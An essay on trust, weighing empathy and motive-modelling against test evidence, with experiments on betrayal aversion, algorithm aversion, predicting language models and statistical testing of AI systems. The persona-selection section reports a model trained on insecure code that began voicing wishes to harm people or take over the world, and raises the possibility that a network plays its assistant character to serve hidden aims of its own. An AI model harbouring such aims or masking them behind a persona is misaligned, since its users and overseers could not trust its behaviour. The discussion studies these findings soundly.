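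Senders know almost nothing about the person they are paired with, so if they expect money back, they must be relying on their view of people in general. But it isn't clear that sending money is trust. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) objects that a single game between anonymous players mostly measures willingness to take risks blindly. Some senders may also just be generous, since every dollar they send becomes three for the recipient. The game shows that people will take a risk on a stranger without a model of him, but it is weaker evidence that they trust him or that they would be right to.

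### Other ways to learn about motives

Sometimes a person needs to know about someone's motives to trust them. Priya wants to know how much Martin cares about paying her back. She could imagine his point of view, but she could also ask him, or ask his landlord whether he takes his debts seriously.

She could also apply a general rule, for example that people are more likely to betray someone when they gain more by it. Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren turned this rule into a measure of temptation in 1998. Suppose a player gets H if he honours another player's trust and C if he betrays it, and the betrayed player is left with B. His temptation is

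(C − H) / (C − B).

With H = $15, C = $22 and B = $8, this comes to 7/14, or 0.5. If betrayal paid him $36 instead of $22, it would be 21/28, or 0.75. Anyone who accepts the rule can expect more betrayals in the second case without imagining themselves in the other player's position.

People often trust without working out the other person's motives, by empathy or any other method. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* describes experiments in which participants deciding whether to trust often didn't look up what the other player would gain from betraying them. They concentrated on what they might win or lose themselves. They understood that a larger gain makes betrayal more likely, but they underestimated how much, and they didn't take full account of their own expectations when they decided. People might well make better decisions about trust if they did work out the other person's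 motives.

Asking the landlord may just leave the imagining to somebody else if he has formed a view of Martin's character, but he may only know that the rent arrives on the first of every month. The case for empathy is stronger for interpreting what people say. If Martin tells Priya that he'll pay her back "unless something comes up", she has to work out what would count as something. A hospital bill presumably would, but it's less clear whether a cheap flight to Lisbon would. She may judge this better by imagining how he would see it than by applying any rule she could state.

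### Predictable but not trusted

Suppose a detective has been following a con artist called Victor for ten years and can tell what he will do from how he sees his victims. Not knowing who she is, Victor asks her for $200 until Friday. She lends it to him and is sure she will get it back, because he always repays a small loan before he asks for a large one. She doesn't trust him, even though she has an accurate model of his motives, which she got by imagining his point of view, and is justified in expecting him to keep his promise.

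Gambetta's account implies that the detective trusts Victor, since she thinks the chance of repayment is high enough for her to cooperate. Hawley's seems to imply it too, because Victor has committed himself to repaying the money and she believes that he will. This seems wrong, because if Victor kept the $200, she would conclude that he had changed his method and would not feel betrayed. Jones's account fits the case better, because Victor notices that the detective is counting on him but sees this as an opportunity rather than a reason to keep his word.

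Kant's neighbours weren't trusting him either, and they could predict him without any model of his motives.

A con artist can also rely on someone's good will without trusting them. In Holton's example, a trickster correctly judges that his victim is kind and relies on that kindness to get her money. Cogley says this isn't trust because a truster believes the other person *owes* her good will, and the trickster doesn't think his victim owes him anything.

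### Whether betrayal costs more than losing

If trusting someone only meant expecting a good enough result, it shouldn't matter whether the risk came from a person or from chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this with 145 people in Boston. Participants could take $10 for certain or a gamble that would pay them either $15 or $8. In one version, another player could honour the participant's trust, which gave them both $15, or betray it, which gave him $22 and the participant $8. The "risky dictator game" kept these payoffs for both players, but a draw from a bowl of marbles decided the result. The last version also used marbles but had no second player.

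Participants didn't know the real chance of getting $15. They stated the lowest chance at which they would take the gamble, and it went ahead only if the real chance was at least that high. The gamble offered a gain of $5 or a loss of $2 compared with the certain $10, so someone who cared only about average winnings should have stated a minimum of 2/(5 + 2), or about 0.29.

| What decided the result | Participants choosing | Mean chance demanded | Median |
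|---|---|---|---|
| Another player | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Marbles, with a second player paid too | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Marbles, with no second player | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

People demanded much better odds from a person than from a bowl of marbles. If p is the lowest chance of a good result they would accept and L is how large the loss feels in dollars, then p = L/(5 + L). The 0.32 they demanded from the marbles would make sense if the bad result felt like losing $2.35, and the 0.54 they demanded from a person would make sense if it felt like losing $5.87. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people dislike betrayal itself, in addition to losing the money.

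*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added 688 people from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. On average, participants in the six countries demanded a chance 15 percentage points higher from a person than from the marbles when both players' payments were the same. The gap ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman. It was not statistically significant in Brazil or China, and in Switzerland it was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

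Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, doubt that the gap has much to do with betrayal. They point out that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and may treat unknown odds about human choices differently again. Bohnet and her colleagues had argued that this shouldn't affect the answers, because someone who would accept a chance of 0.4 should write down 0.4, whatever she guesses the real chance to be. Li and colleagues reply that people don't reason so neatly. Participants had to answer before they learned the real chance, so they may have treated the exercise as a single gamble with unknown odds. They could then have demanded a higher chance when the outcome depended on a person, without any special dislike of betrayal.

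When Li and colleagues ran an experiment that measured attitudes to unknown odds separately, they found no betrayal aversion. Participants were instead less sensitive to how likely other people were to be trustworthy than to the odds in a game of chance. They preferred to bet on chance when a good result was likely, and on a person when it was unlikely.

In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) made sure that, on average, people thought they were equally likely to win in a trust game and in a lottery. Across two studies with 841 participants, people were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery. The researchers think this is because people feel uncomfortable showing a stranger that they distrust him, even if they have doubts about him.

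Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of betrayal aversion in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*. They told 42 participants the odds of each gamble, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Taking a gamble would either double a small stake or lose half of it. Participants gambled less often when a partner would take the money they lost than when they would lose it by chance. Unknown odds can't easily explain that result, but some people may have refused because they didn't want anyone to profit from their loss. The risky dictator game addresses that problem by paying the second player even when chance decides. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, which varied how the uncertainty about the other player was resolved, also reports a substantial effect.

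The experiments' results conflict, so they can't show that people generally require better odds when relying on another person than when relying on chance. Even consistent results would measure only the odds people require before taking a risk on someone, not whether that person deserves their trust. The cases of Kant's neighbours and Victor are better evidence that trust involves more than prediction.

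### Forecasting behaviour and judging trustworthiness

D'Cruz and colleagues argue that predicting what a person will do differs from judging whether they are trustworthy. One of their examples is GH, who wrote to a newspaper advice column. She had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own. After leaving her partner she repaid the debt at £60 a month, but her credit score was still so low that she couldn't buy a home. The score reflected the missed payments but not the reason for them. The columnist understood the reason and saw that they didn't show GH to be careless about her debts.

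More data might improve the lender's forecast without fixing this. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine a system finding that people in Tottenham are more likely to repay loans when the local football team is winning. That would help predict repayments, but nobody would accept a run of defeats as an excuse for missing one. A history of abuse would excuse the repayments GH missed even if it turned out not to help predict repayments at all.

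Their other example concerns a friend who has promised to collect someone from the airport. In one version, he doesn't turn up because his partner has had a severe allergic reaction and he has rushed her to hospital. Missing the pickup doesn't make him less trustworthy. In the other, he turns up, but only because he happened to hear airports mentioned on the radio that morning and remembered his promise, so he deserves less trust than his perfect record suggests.

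In these cases, understanding the reasons also improves the forecast, because it helps to show which parts of a record will carry over to a new occasion. The friend who went to the hospital will probably come next time, while the one who needed the radio may well forget. With GH, the forecast can differ from the judgement of her trustworthiness. If people who have escaped abusive relationships were more likely to miss payments for a few years, a lender could correctly expect more missed payments from her without having grounds to call her untrustworthy.

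D'Cruz and colleagues think that only empathy can reveal whether someone's circumstances excuse what they did. But the columnist knew GH's circumstances because GH had described them, and a reader who felt nothing for her could still apply the principle that people aren't to blame for what an abuser stops them from doing. D'Cruz and colleagues reply to a version of this point that somebody first has to decide that abuse counts as an excuse, and that this requires taking the victim's perspective. The reply is more convincing for new excuses than for familiar ones. They also wrote in 2022 that AI systems could not recognise such excuses. A present-day language model given GH's letter would probably identify the excuse, although they might deny that it had understood her reasons.

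They accept that algorithms often forecast better than people. They cite a simple rule that predicts which defendants will fail to appear in court, using only a person's age and number of missed court dates, and does better than almost all human bail judges. They also accept that a track record is enough in some fields, such as detecting skin cancer from an image. Their case for empathy is that it can make a judgement of someone's character fairer, even when it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

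### Where empathy matters most

A weaker version of the original view still holds, which is that empathy matters most when the person has little track record, the situation is new and the outcome depends on their motives. For example, a single mother with a terminal illness has to choose a guardian for her six-year-old daughter. The friend she has in mind has never brought up a child. The mother can't foresee what her daughter will need at fifteen, and she won't be there to object if the friend neglects the girl. The girl's future will depend largely on what the friend cares about and how she sees the child.

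The mother can ask her friend about religion or schools, but she can only ask the questions she has thought of. Imagining how her friend would react if the girl wanted to leave school at sixteen might tell her something that a list of answers couldn't. If she were choosing a surgeon for her daughter, she would learn much more from the results of the surgeon's previous operations than from trying to imagine how the surgeon sees the world.

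The finance manager's problem with the Friday email falls somewhere in between. Her colleague has a long record, but it doesn't include an email like this one, so she has to imagine whether he would resist the pressure. That would matter less if she required him to ring every supplier who changes their bank details. The more his job consists of following rules like this, the less she needs to know about how he thinks.

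Empathy matters most when a truster has only a thin record to go on, which is also when it is hardest to check. She may not discover that she has misread someone until it is too late, and people are not especially good at reading one another even when they know each other well. So the mother should also talk to people who have seen her friend tired, short of money and looking after someone else's children.

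## Whether people can model AI systems as they model people

The argument about AI systems also assumes that people cannot predict these systems by imagining their point of view. Kidder thinks this inability helps explain why people often distrust algorithms, even when they have evidence that the algorithms are competent. Suppose a bank's software gives a man a low credit score. He might imagine how a bank manager would see his application, but he can't put himself in the software's position. He may also suspect that the software took no account of his point of view and so missed whatever makes his case unusual.

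On this account, algorithms seem opaque because people can't use empathy to work out why they produce the results they do, and rigid because they show no empathy themselves. Kidder cites a 2022 study by Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz as evidence about rigidity. Participants preferred moral judgements that people made with discretion to those of an algorithm that strictly applied human-made fairness principles. The principles were transparent, so opacity can't fully explain this preference.

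### Distrust of competent algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this kind of distrust in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake.

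Kidder's explanation fits the reaction to mistakes fairly well. If a human forecaster goes wrong because she overreacted to one piece of news, an observer can imagine doing the same and guess whether she will do it again, which he can't do with an algorithm. But if people avoided algorithms only because they couldn't imagine an algorithm's perspective, watching one perform shouldn't make much difference. They might instead expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a single error shocks them more.

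A follow-up suggests that having some control over an algorithm may also matter. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to modify the forecasts gave them some control, but no insight into how the algorithm produced them.

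In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had not first seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may account for some of the difference between the two results. Neither result supports a general rule that people distrust whatever they can't empathise with.

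Chatbots complicate Kidder's explanation further. He had credit scores and parole decisions in mind when he wrote of AI's "extreme empathy deficits". *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, observes that scientists and laypeople have marvelled at ChatGPT's ability to simulate empathy. The paper suggests that such expressions could improve people's welfare, but acknowledges serious pitfalls. (Jason D'Cruz, a co-author, also argued that judging someone's trustworthiness takes empathy.) Kidder thought algorithms couldn't give users evidence of having grasped their situation, but a chatbot can now produce what looks like that evidence.

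A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may grasp little of what a user wants. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested how well six models could anticipate what users wanted from an answer. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average, and the strongest model anticipated only about 40 per cent of them, even when it could make far more guesses than there were expectations. The models did better on organisation and presentation than on practical or compliance requirements. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a tenant might therefore get a warm, tidy draft that overlooks the legal notice period.

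### Whether there is a point of view to take up

The philosopher Brittney Currie argues that people can't empathise with ChatGPT at all, however much they feel that they do. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, works through three accounts of what empathy is. On the first, it means feeling something like what another feels, or at least making sense of their emotion. On the second, which she takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, it means understanding what someone values in the particular way they value it. Currie imagines an activist called Sarah who is deciding whether to leave her home by the sea for law school. Knowing that Sarah values "community" isn't enough to understand her dilemma, because what she would miss is her own community and her own beach. On the third account, empathy means grasping another's beliefs, desires and goals. Currie's case against all three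 comes to this:

1. To empathise with something, a person has to take up its emotions, values or beliefs.
2. ChatGPT has no emotions, values or beliefs.
3. So people cannot empathise with ChatGPT.

The conclusion follows, but the claim that ChatGPT has no beliefs is open to dispute. Currie argues that the program learns which words tend to occur together and never evaluates a statement as true or false. It always answers that Paris is the capital of France, but she thinks a believer must do more than give consistent answers. People who learn that a woman called Linda is campaigning against unfair treatment on Mars may start to treat their female colleagues there differently. Currie says that telling ChatGPT about Linda wouldn't change its other behaviour, because it doesn't learn from conversations and loses what a user told it once the conversation is gone.

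That shows at most that its beliefs would be short-lived. A man with severe amnesia may forget within minutes that it is raining, but he believed it when he picked up his umbrella. It is less clear what happens when developers do train a model on new facts. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But when the psychologist James McClelland and a team at Stanford taught people and language models the same new material, the people generalised robustly from it and the retrained models largely failed to.

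Currie also quotes ChatGPT denying that it has personal preferences. She admits that one could object that its training produced that answer, so the denial is poor evidence of whether it has preferences.

Even if ChatGPT has none of these states, people may be able to predict it by attributing them, as Dennett's chess player does with a computer. Simulation doesn't obviously need real states either. When Priya imagines what Martin will do on payday, her prediction is right if she reaches the same decision he does, whatever produced his. Currie allows that readers can imagine the goals of a character in a novel from the traits the author gave them. Sherlock Holmes has no beliefs because he doesn't exist, but anyone who has read a few of the stories can predict that he will notice the mud on a visitor's boots.

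Readers can do this because Arthur Conan Doyle kept Holmes in character. So attributing mental states to a chatbot could yield good predictions if something keeps its behaviour in line with them. (On accounts of trust that require good will, the good will might still have to be real.)

### Talking to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes a reason why people might be able to model AI systems as they model people. Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. Much of that text is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some grasp of what they want and believe. In one example, the model receives the start of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. The model continues the story by having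 David write her a lukewarm reference.

In a second phase, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing answers that are helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines a character the model could already portray. On their view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a person in a story. They attribute beliefs and goals to that character but are more wary of attributing them to the network that generates it.

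Their best evidence concerns how training in one area affects behaviour in another. Researchers found that a model they had trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Nothing about programming explains this, but someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training may have made the character more malicious in general. The wider change didn't occur when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because a programmer who writes insecure code on request isn't being malicious.

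These results show that thinking about character can make sense of behaviour that would otherwise seem bizarre. They are weaker evidence that it lets people predict such behaviour, because the insecure-code result was a surprise and was explained only afterwards. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for. They leave open the possibility that the underlying network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. In that case, a user who understood the character perfectly could be as wrong as someone who understood only the part a con artist was playing.

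A model's character can also change. For a short time, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments, according to Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. Anthropic describes its attempts to shape its models' character as "more of an art than a science".

A consistent human character can also mislead people. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A human shopkeeper who said that would probably do it, but Claude couldn't because it had no body.

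### Shared history and emotional cues

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, thinks that trust in a machine starts with empathy, whereas researchers usually suppose that it comes from judging how reliable the machine is. On his account, people first relate to a robot or an AI system as something like another mind, which he calls an "otheroid", and a basic form of trust can then grow as they build a rich history with it. His earlier paper, *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation* (2023), contrasts this basic trust, a relation that people experience, with the secondary trust they reach by weighing evidence.

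Currie would say that such people are only projecting a point of view onto the machine. This isn't much of a problem for Safdari if he is describing how trust begins, since people can come to trust something through a projection. But it matters if people want to know whether the machine deserves their trust.

A long history with a chatbot can help people model it by showing how it has behaved. But the company behind the chatbot can change it at any time, which can make that history a poor guide to its future behavior. For example, the companion app Replika gives each user a digital partner with its own personality. Masotti reports in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that some users were very distressed when the app's owner removed certain features.

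Masotti is mainly concerned with emotional cues. Suppose a driver breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers stop. One smiles and sounds worried about her, while the other offers help in a monotone with a blank face. She will probably trust the first more, and Masotti thinks this is usually sensible among people, since those who express compassion generally want to help. Signs of guilt work similarly. If a friend who spread gossip apologises in a flat voice, her promise not to do it again sounds insincere.

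Chatbots can produce the same cues without the motives that usually go with them. In one of Masotti's examples, a digital companion called Sandra offends a user called Jason. It then says it feels horrible and won't do it again, while its on-screen face looks pained. Jason forgives it and expects it to do better.

Jason can learn less from Sandra's guilty apology than from a friend's. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 80 per cent of people who are going to do better look guilty when they apologise, and so do 20 per cent of those who aren't. A guilty look then multiplies the odds that someone will do better by 0.80/0.20, or four. If Sandra gives the same pained apology after every complaint, Jason would see it whether or not the program was going to offend him again. The ratio is then 1/1, so the odds don't change and he learns nothing from the apology. Sandra might still be reliable,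 but Jason would need some other reason to think so.

Some emotional expressions in machines may carry information. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A user could learn to treat this as a warning, but only by observing what accompanies it in that system. Masotti makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which often bare their teeth in what looks like a smile when they are afraid.

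Knowing how a machine works doesn't reliably stop people from responding to it socially. Masotti cites research in which people were overly polite when giving computers feedback, while denying that computers have feelings. In a 2001 study at MIT, Sherry Turkle and colleagues introduced thirty children to a robot called Cog. One of its developers spent about half an hour showing each child how it followed movement and copied behaviour, until all the child saw was a list of instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Adults may be less easily charmed, but Masotti doubts that regularly telling users a chatbot has no feelings would help much.

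### What one answer suggests about the next

People judge each other by signs of competence as well as good will. If the finance manager sees a new clerk sort out a difficult foreign invoice, she will assume he can add up a column of figures. She may well assume the same about the AI system if it sorts out a similar invoice.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this pattern of inference the "human generalization function". To measure it, they asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

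Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, since knowing how well a model answers questions about a television sitcom, for example, tells people little about its arithmetic. When people did change their estimates, they did so in fairly regular ways, and a small language model called BERT could learn to predict when. BERT predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones, with an average probability of 0.46 against 0.32. For instance, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour would be more likely to lower people's confidence in the model's chemistry than a right answer would be to raise it.

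People could be badly wrong when they used a model's answer to one question to predict how it would do on another. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but gave the wrong answer when asked which was clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

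A more capable model can be worse to rely on if its successes lead people to use it for tasks it fails at. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. She correctly uses the first model only for arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. The second model does so well on multivariable calculus that she uses it for all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If each right answer gains her G and each wrong one loses her L, she nets 100G from the first model and 200G − 100L from the second, so the second leaves her worse off whenever L is greater than G.

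To see whether this happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's estimates matched their performance. For each question, the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the estimated probability people gave to a correct answer after seeing the model answer another question, y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Someone with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This is the manager's rule from earlier, with α equal to L/G.

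| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models when little was at stake. But at the 99 per cent threshold it did worst, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

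The gap at 99 per cent is tiny, though. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong, and the scores correspond to an average confidence of roughly 0.62 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues calculated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of the difference could be chance. They also used BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The results do show that people were much too confident about the questions both models got wrong.

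### Predicting newer models

Llama-2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Users have also had time to get used to language models, which Vafa and colleagues expected might change how people generalise. But later studies give reasons to doubt that predicting the models' behaviour has become easy.

A model's abilities can be uneven within a single subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that expertise in particular subjects didn't explain the variation. A model might estimate people's incomes well from a set of census records but estimate their commuting times badly from the same records, so testing it on incomes would be little help in predicting how well it estimates commuting times.

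Rewording a question may also make a model's answers differ from people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) criticises the use of language models as stand-ins for people in psychology experiments. It argues that when a model gives the same answers as people to one set of questions, there is no theoretical reason to expect the match to hold for other questions, even reworded versions of the same ones. Researchers would therefore have to check the match again for each new domain and question. A user who predicts a model's answers by asking what she would say herself faces the same problem.

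People and models can also draw different conclusions from the same examples. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared the two on a game in which players infer a concept from numbers that belong to it. Someone who sees 16 might guess that the concept is powers of two, or numbers close to 16. People used both kinds of guess flexibly and could generalise from a single example. The models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples to generalise.

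People predict one another much better by asking than by imagining, so the manager could try asking the AI system how well it would do. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. When given examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others didn't.

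In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions. They were right 61 per cent of the time without seeing the model's explanations and 63 per cent with them. Without explanations, they got 76 per cent right when the follow-up changed only some of the wording or context. They did worst when it reversed an assumption in the original question, getting 36 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4 is no longer a recent model, and 28 people are too few to show how well users in general would predict the latest models.

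People can predict some algorithms very well. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' ideas of an algorithm's objective with the actual one. Participants whose idea fully matched the objective predicted the algorithm's behaviour correctly 97.5 per cent of the time. Many others predicted well with a partly or completely different idea, so an accurate model wasn't always necessary. Identifying the objective was harder. For algorithms that were available, compact and aligned, 61 per cent of participants had a close or complete match, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the other algorithms. The manager has no short statement of the AI system's objective that would tell her what it will do with the Friday email, and its fluent, friendly answers may lead her to think she doesn't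 need one.

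## The case for relying on test results alone

The finance manager can't predict what the AI system will do with the Friday email by imagining its point of view, but perhaps she doesn't need to. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually come to trust the device. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) uses both examples to argue that anyone deciding whether to trust an AI system should find out how it behaves, and that understanding its inner workings can help but isn't required.

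### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually test a system on held-out data, meaning cases they kept out of its training. The vendor might have collected 10,000 old invoices, trained the system on 9,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. If it had tested the system on the training invoices, a program that had memorised them would have scored 100 per cent and might still have been useless on new ones.

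The statistician Leo Breiman defended judging algorithms by their test results in 2001. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) recounts that he treated nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and looked for the algorithm that best predicted the outputs in a test set. The theory behind this approach assumes only that every case comes independently from the same unknown distribution.

For the manager, this means the test invoices should resemble a random sample of the invoices she will give the system. If they do, the system's error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate in her office, however it works internally. A pollster can likewise estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why people vote as they do. The manager's estimate may be badly wrong if the test invoices came from a different sort of firm, or from before scammers changed their methods.

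### How many tests are enough

Even a system that passes every test may fail on cases that the tests happened to miss. This time, let p be the chance that the system gets a case *wrong*. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A poor system could therefore pass by luck. To make the chance of this no more than 5 per cent, the tester needs the n that solves

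(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 59 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes just under 3,000 tests without a failure. When the maximum acceptable failure rate, p, is small, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p, so a standard ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. A system that fails once needs 93 tests rather than 59 to meet the 5 per cent standard.

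When a wrong payment costs $190, the manager needs the system to be right at least 95 per cent of the time, so 59 tests without an error are enough. When it costs $990, she needs 99 per cent, which takes 299 such tests. She can't conclude much from the vendor's figure of 98 per cent until she knows how many invoices were tested. If the system got 98 out of 100 right, its true rate could be as low as about 94 per cent, which is below even her lower threshold. If it got 980 out of 1,000 right, she can be equally confident that the true rate is at least 97 per cent.

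An average can also hide rare, expensive failures. Suppose that one payment request in 2,000 is a scam like the Friday email, that each successful scam costs the firm $50,000, and that the system fails to catch any of them. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is only 0.05 per cent. It has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests, because that is the chance that none of them includes a scam. The scams would cost the firm an average of $25 per payment, while skipping the check saves only $10.

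The manager can deal with this by testing for scams separately. If the system resists 59 out of 59 scam emails, she can rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent on such emails, which would bring the average cost down to $1.25 or less. But somebody first has to think of the scams and make them resemble the ones real criminals will send.

### Testing cars on the road

When failures are very rare, as in driving, showing that a system is safe takes a great deal of testing. In a 2016 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American crashes caused about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about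 twelve and a half years, and its engineers would presumably have replaced the software by then.

Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The study covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 per cent fewer in which someone was thought to have suffered a serious injury or worse.

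These cases come from actual use, so for those cities the researchers didn't have to assume that a test track resembled the road. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and they had to adjust their figures for human drivers because police records miss many crashes. The results also provide little evidence about driving in snow. Over 56.7 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 fatal crashes, with a 54 per cent chance of having none. So even if the cars had no fatal crashes over that distance, it wouldn't show that they were less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

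A passenger in a self-driving car in Phoenix has good evidence that the car is unlikely to injure her, even if she knows nothing about how it decides when to brake.

### Shen's argument

Shen extends this reasoning from cars to AI systems in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust an AI system is to judge that it is likely to meet a particular contract.
2. Whether it meets the contract depends on its behaviour, so the judgement should rest on evidence about behaviour.
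3. Someone who can run the system at will can get evidence about its behaviour on any task and any data.
4. So being able to run the system at will is sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and interpretability is not necessary.
5. With complex systems, studying the inner workings without running the system is not enough to establish how it will behave.
6. So for such systems interpretability is not sufficient, and being able to run the system is necessary.

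A contract in this sense specifies the cases the system will face, what it should do with them, and what counts as success. The manager's contract might cover next year's payment requests and require the system to pay genuine invoices on time and never accept new bank details without confirmation. Shen measures how much trust a system deserves by the probability that it will succeed, given all the evidence about its behaviour. He counts fairness and privacy as possible terms of a contract if someone can define them precisely enough for a computer to check.

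The second premise leaves out motives, which matter on many accounts of trust between people. Shen defends the omission by treating an AI system as a deterministic function without memory, so the same input always produces the same output. He thinks such a function is a tool and can't have good will or integrity. It can also undergo tests that no person could. The manager can give the system the same email a hundred times and change only the supplier's name, but she can't make her colleague relive a Friday afternoon.

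Many systems choose their words partly at random, but Shen can count the random numbers as part of the input. He could do the same with whatever an assistant remembers from earlier conversations or finds on the internet. This preserves the assumption that the system is deterministic, but the input then includes the email, months of stored notes and whatever a web page contains that day, and the manager can't repeat or control all of that. Shen accepts that when a system acts on inputs beyond the user's control, it becomes less deterministic from her point of view. If the vendor updates the software, she also has a different function, and her old tests may not apply to it.

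The third premise is true if it means that she can try any email she likes. Whether that gives her enough evidence depends on whether the contract is what Shen calls accessible or inaccessible. A contract is accessible if the tester has plenty of independent samples of the cases the system will face, and clear definitions of what it should do with them. She can then estimate the system's success rate directly, as with ordinary invoices. A contract is inaccessible if the cases aren't available, as with next year's scams, or if nobody has specified the task properly. She then has to infer how the system will behave from how it does on other cases.

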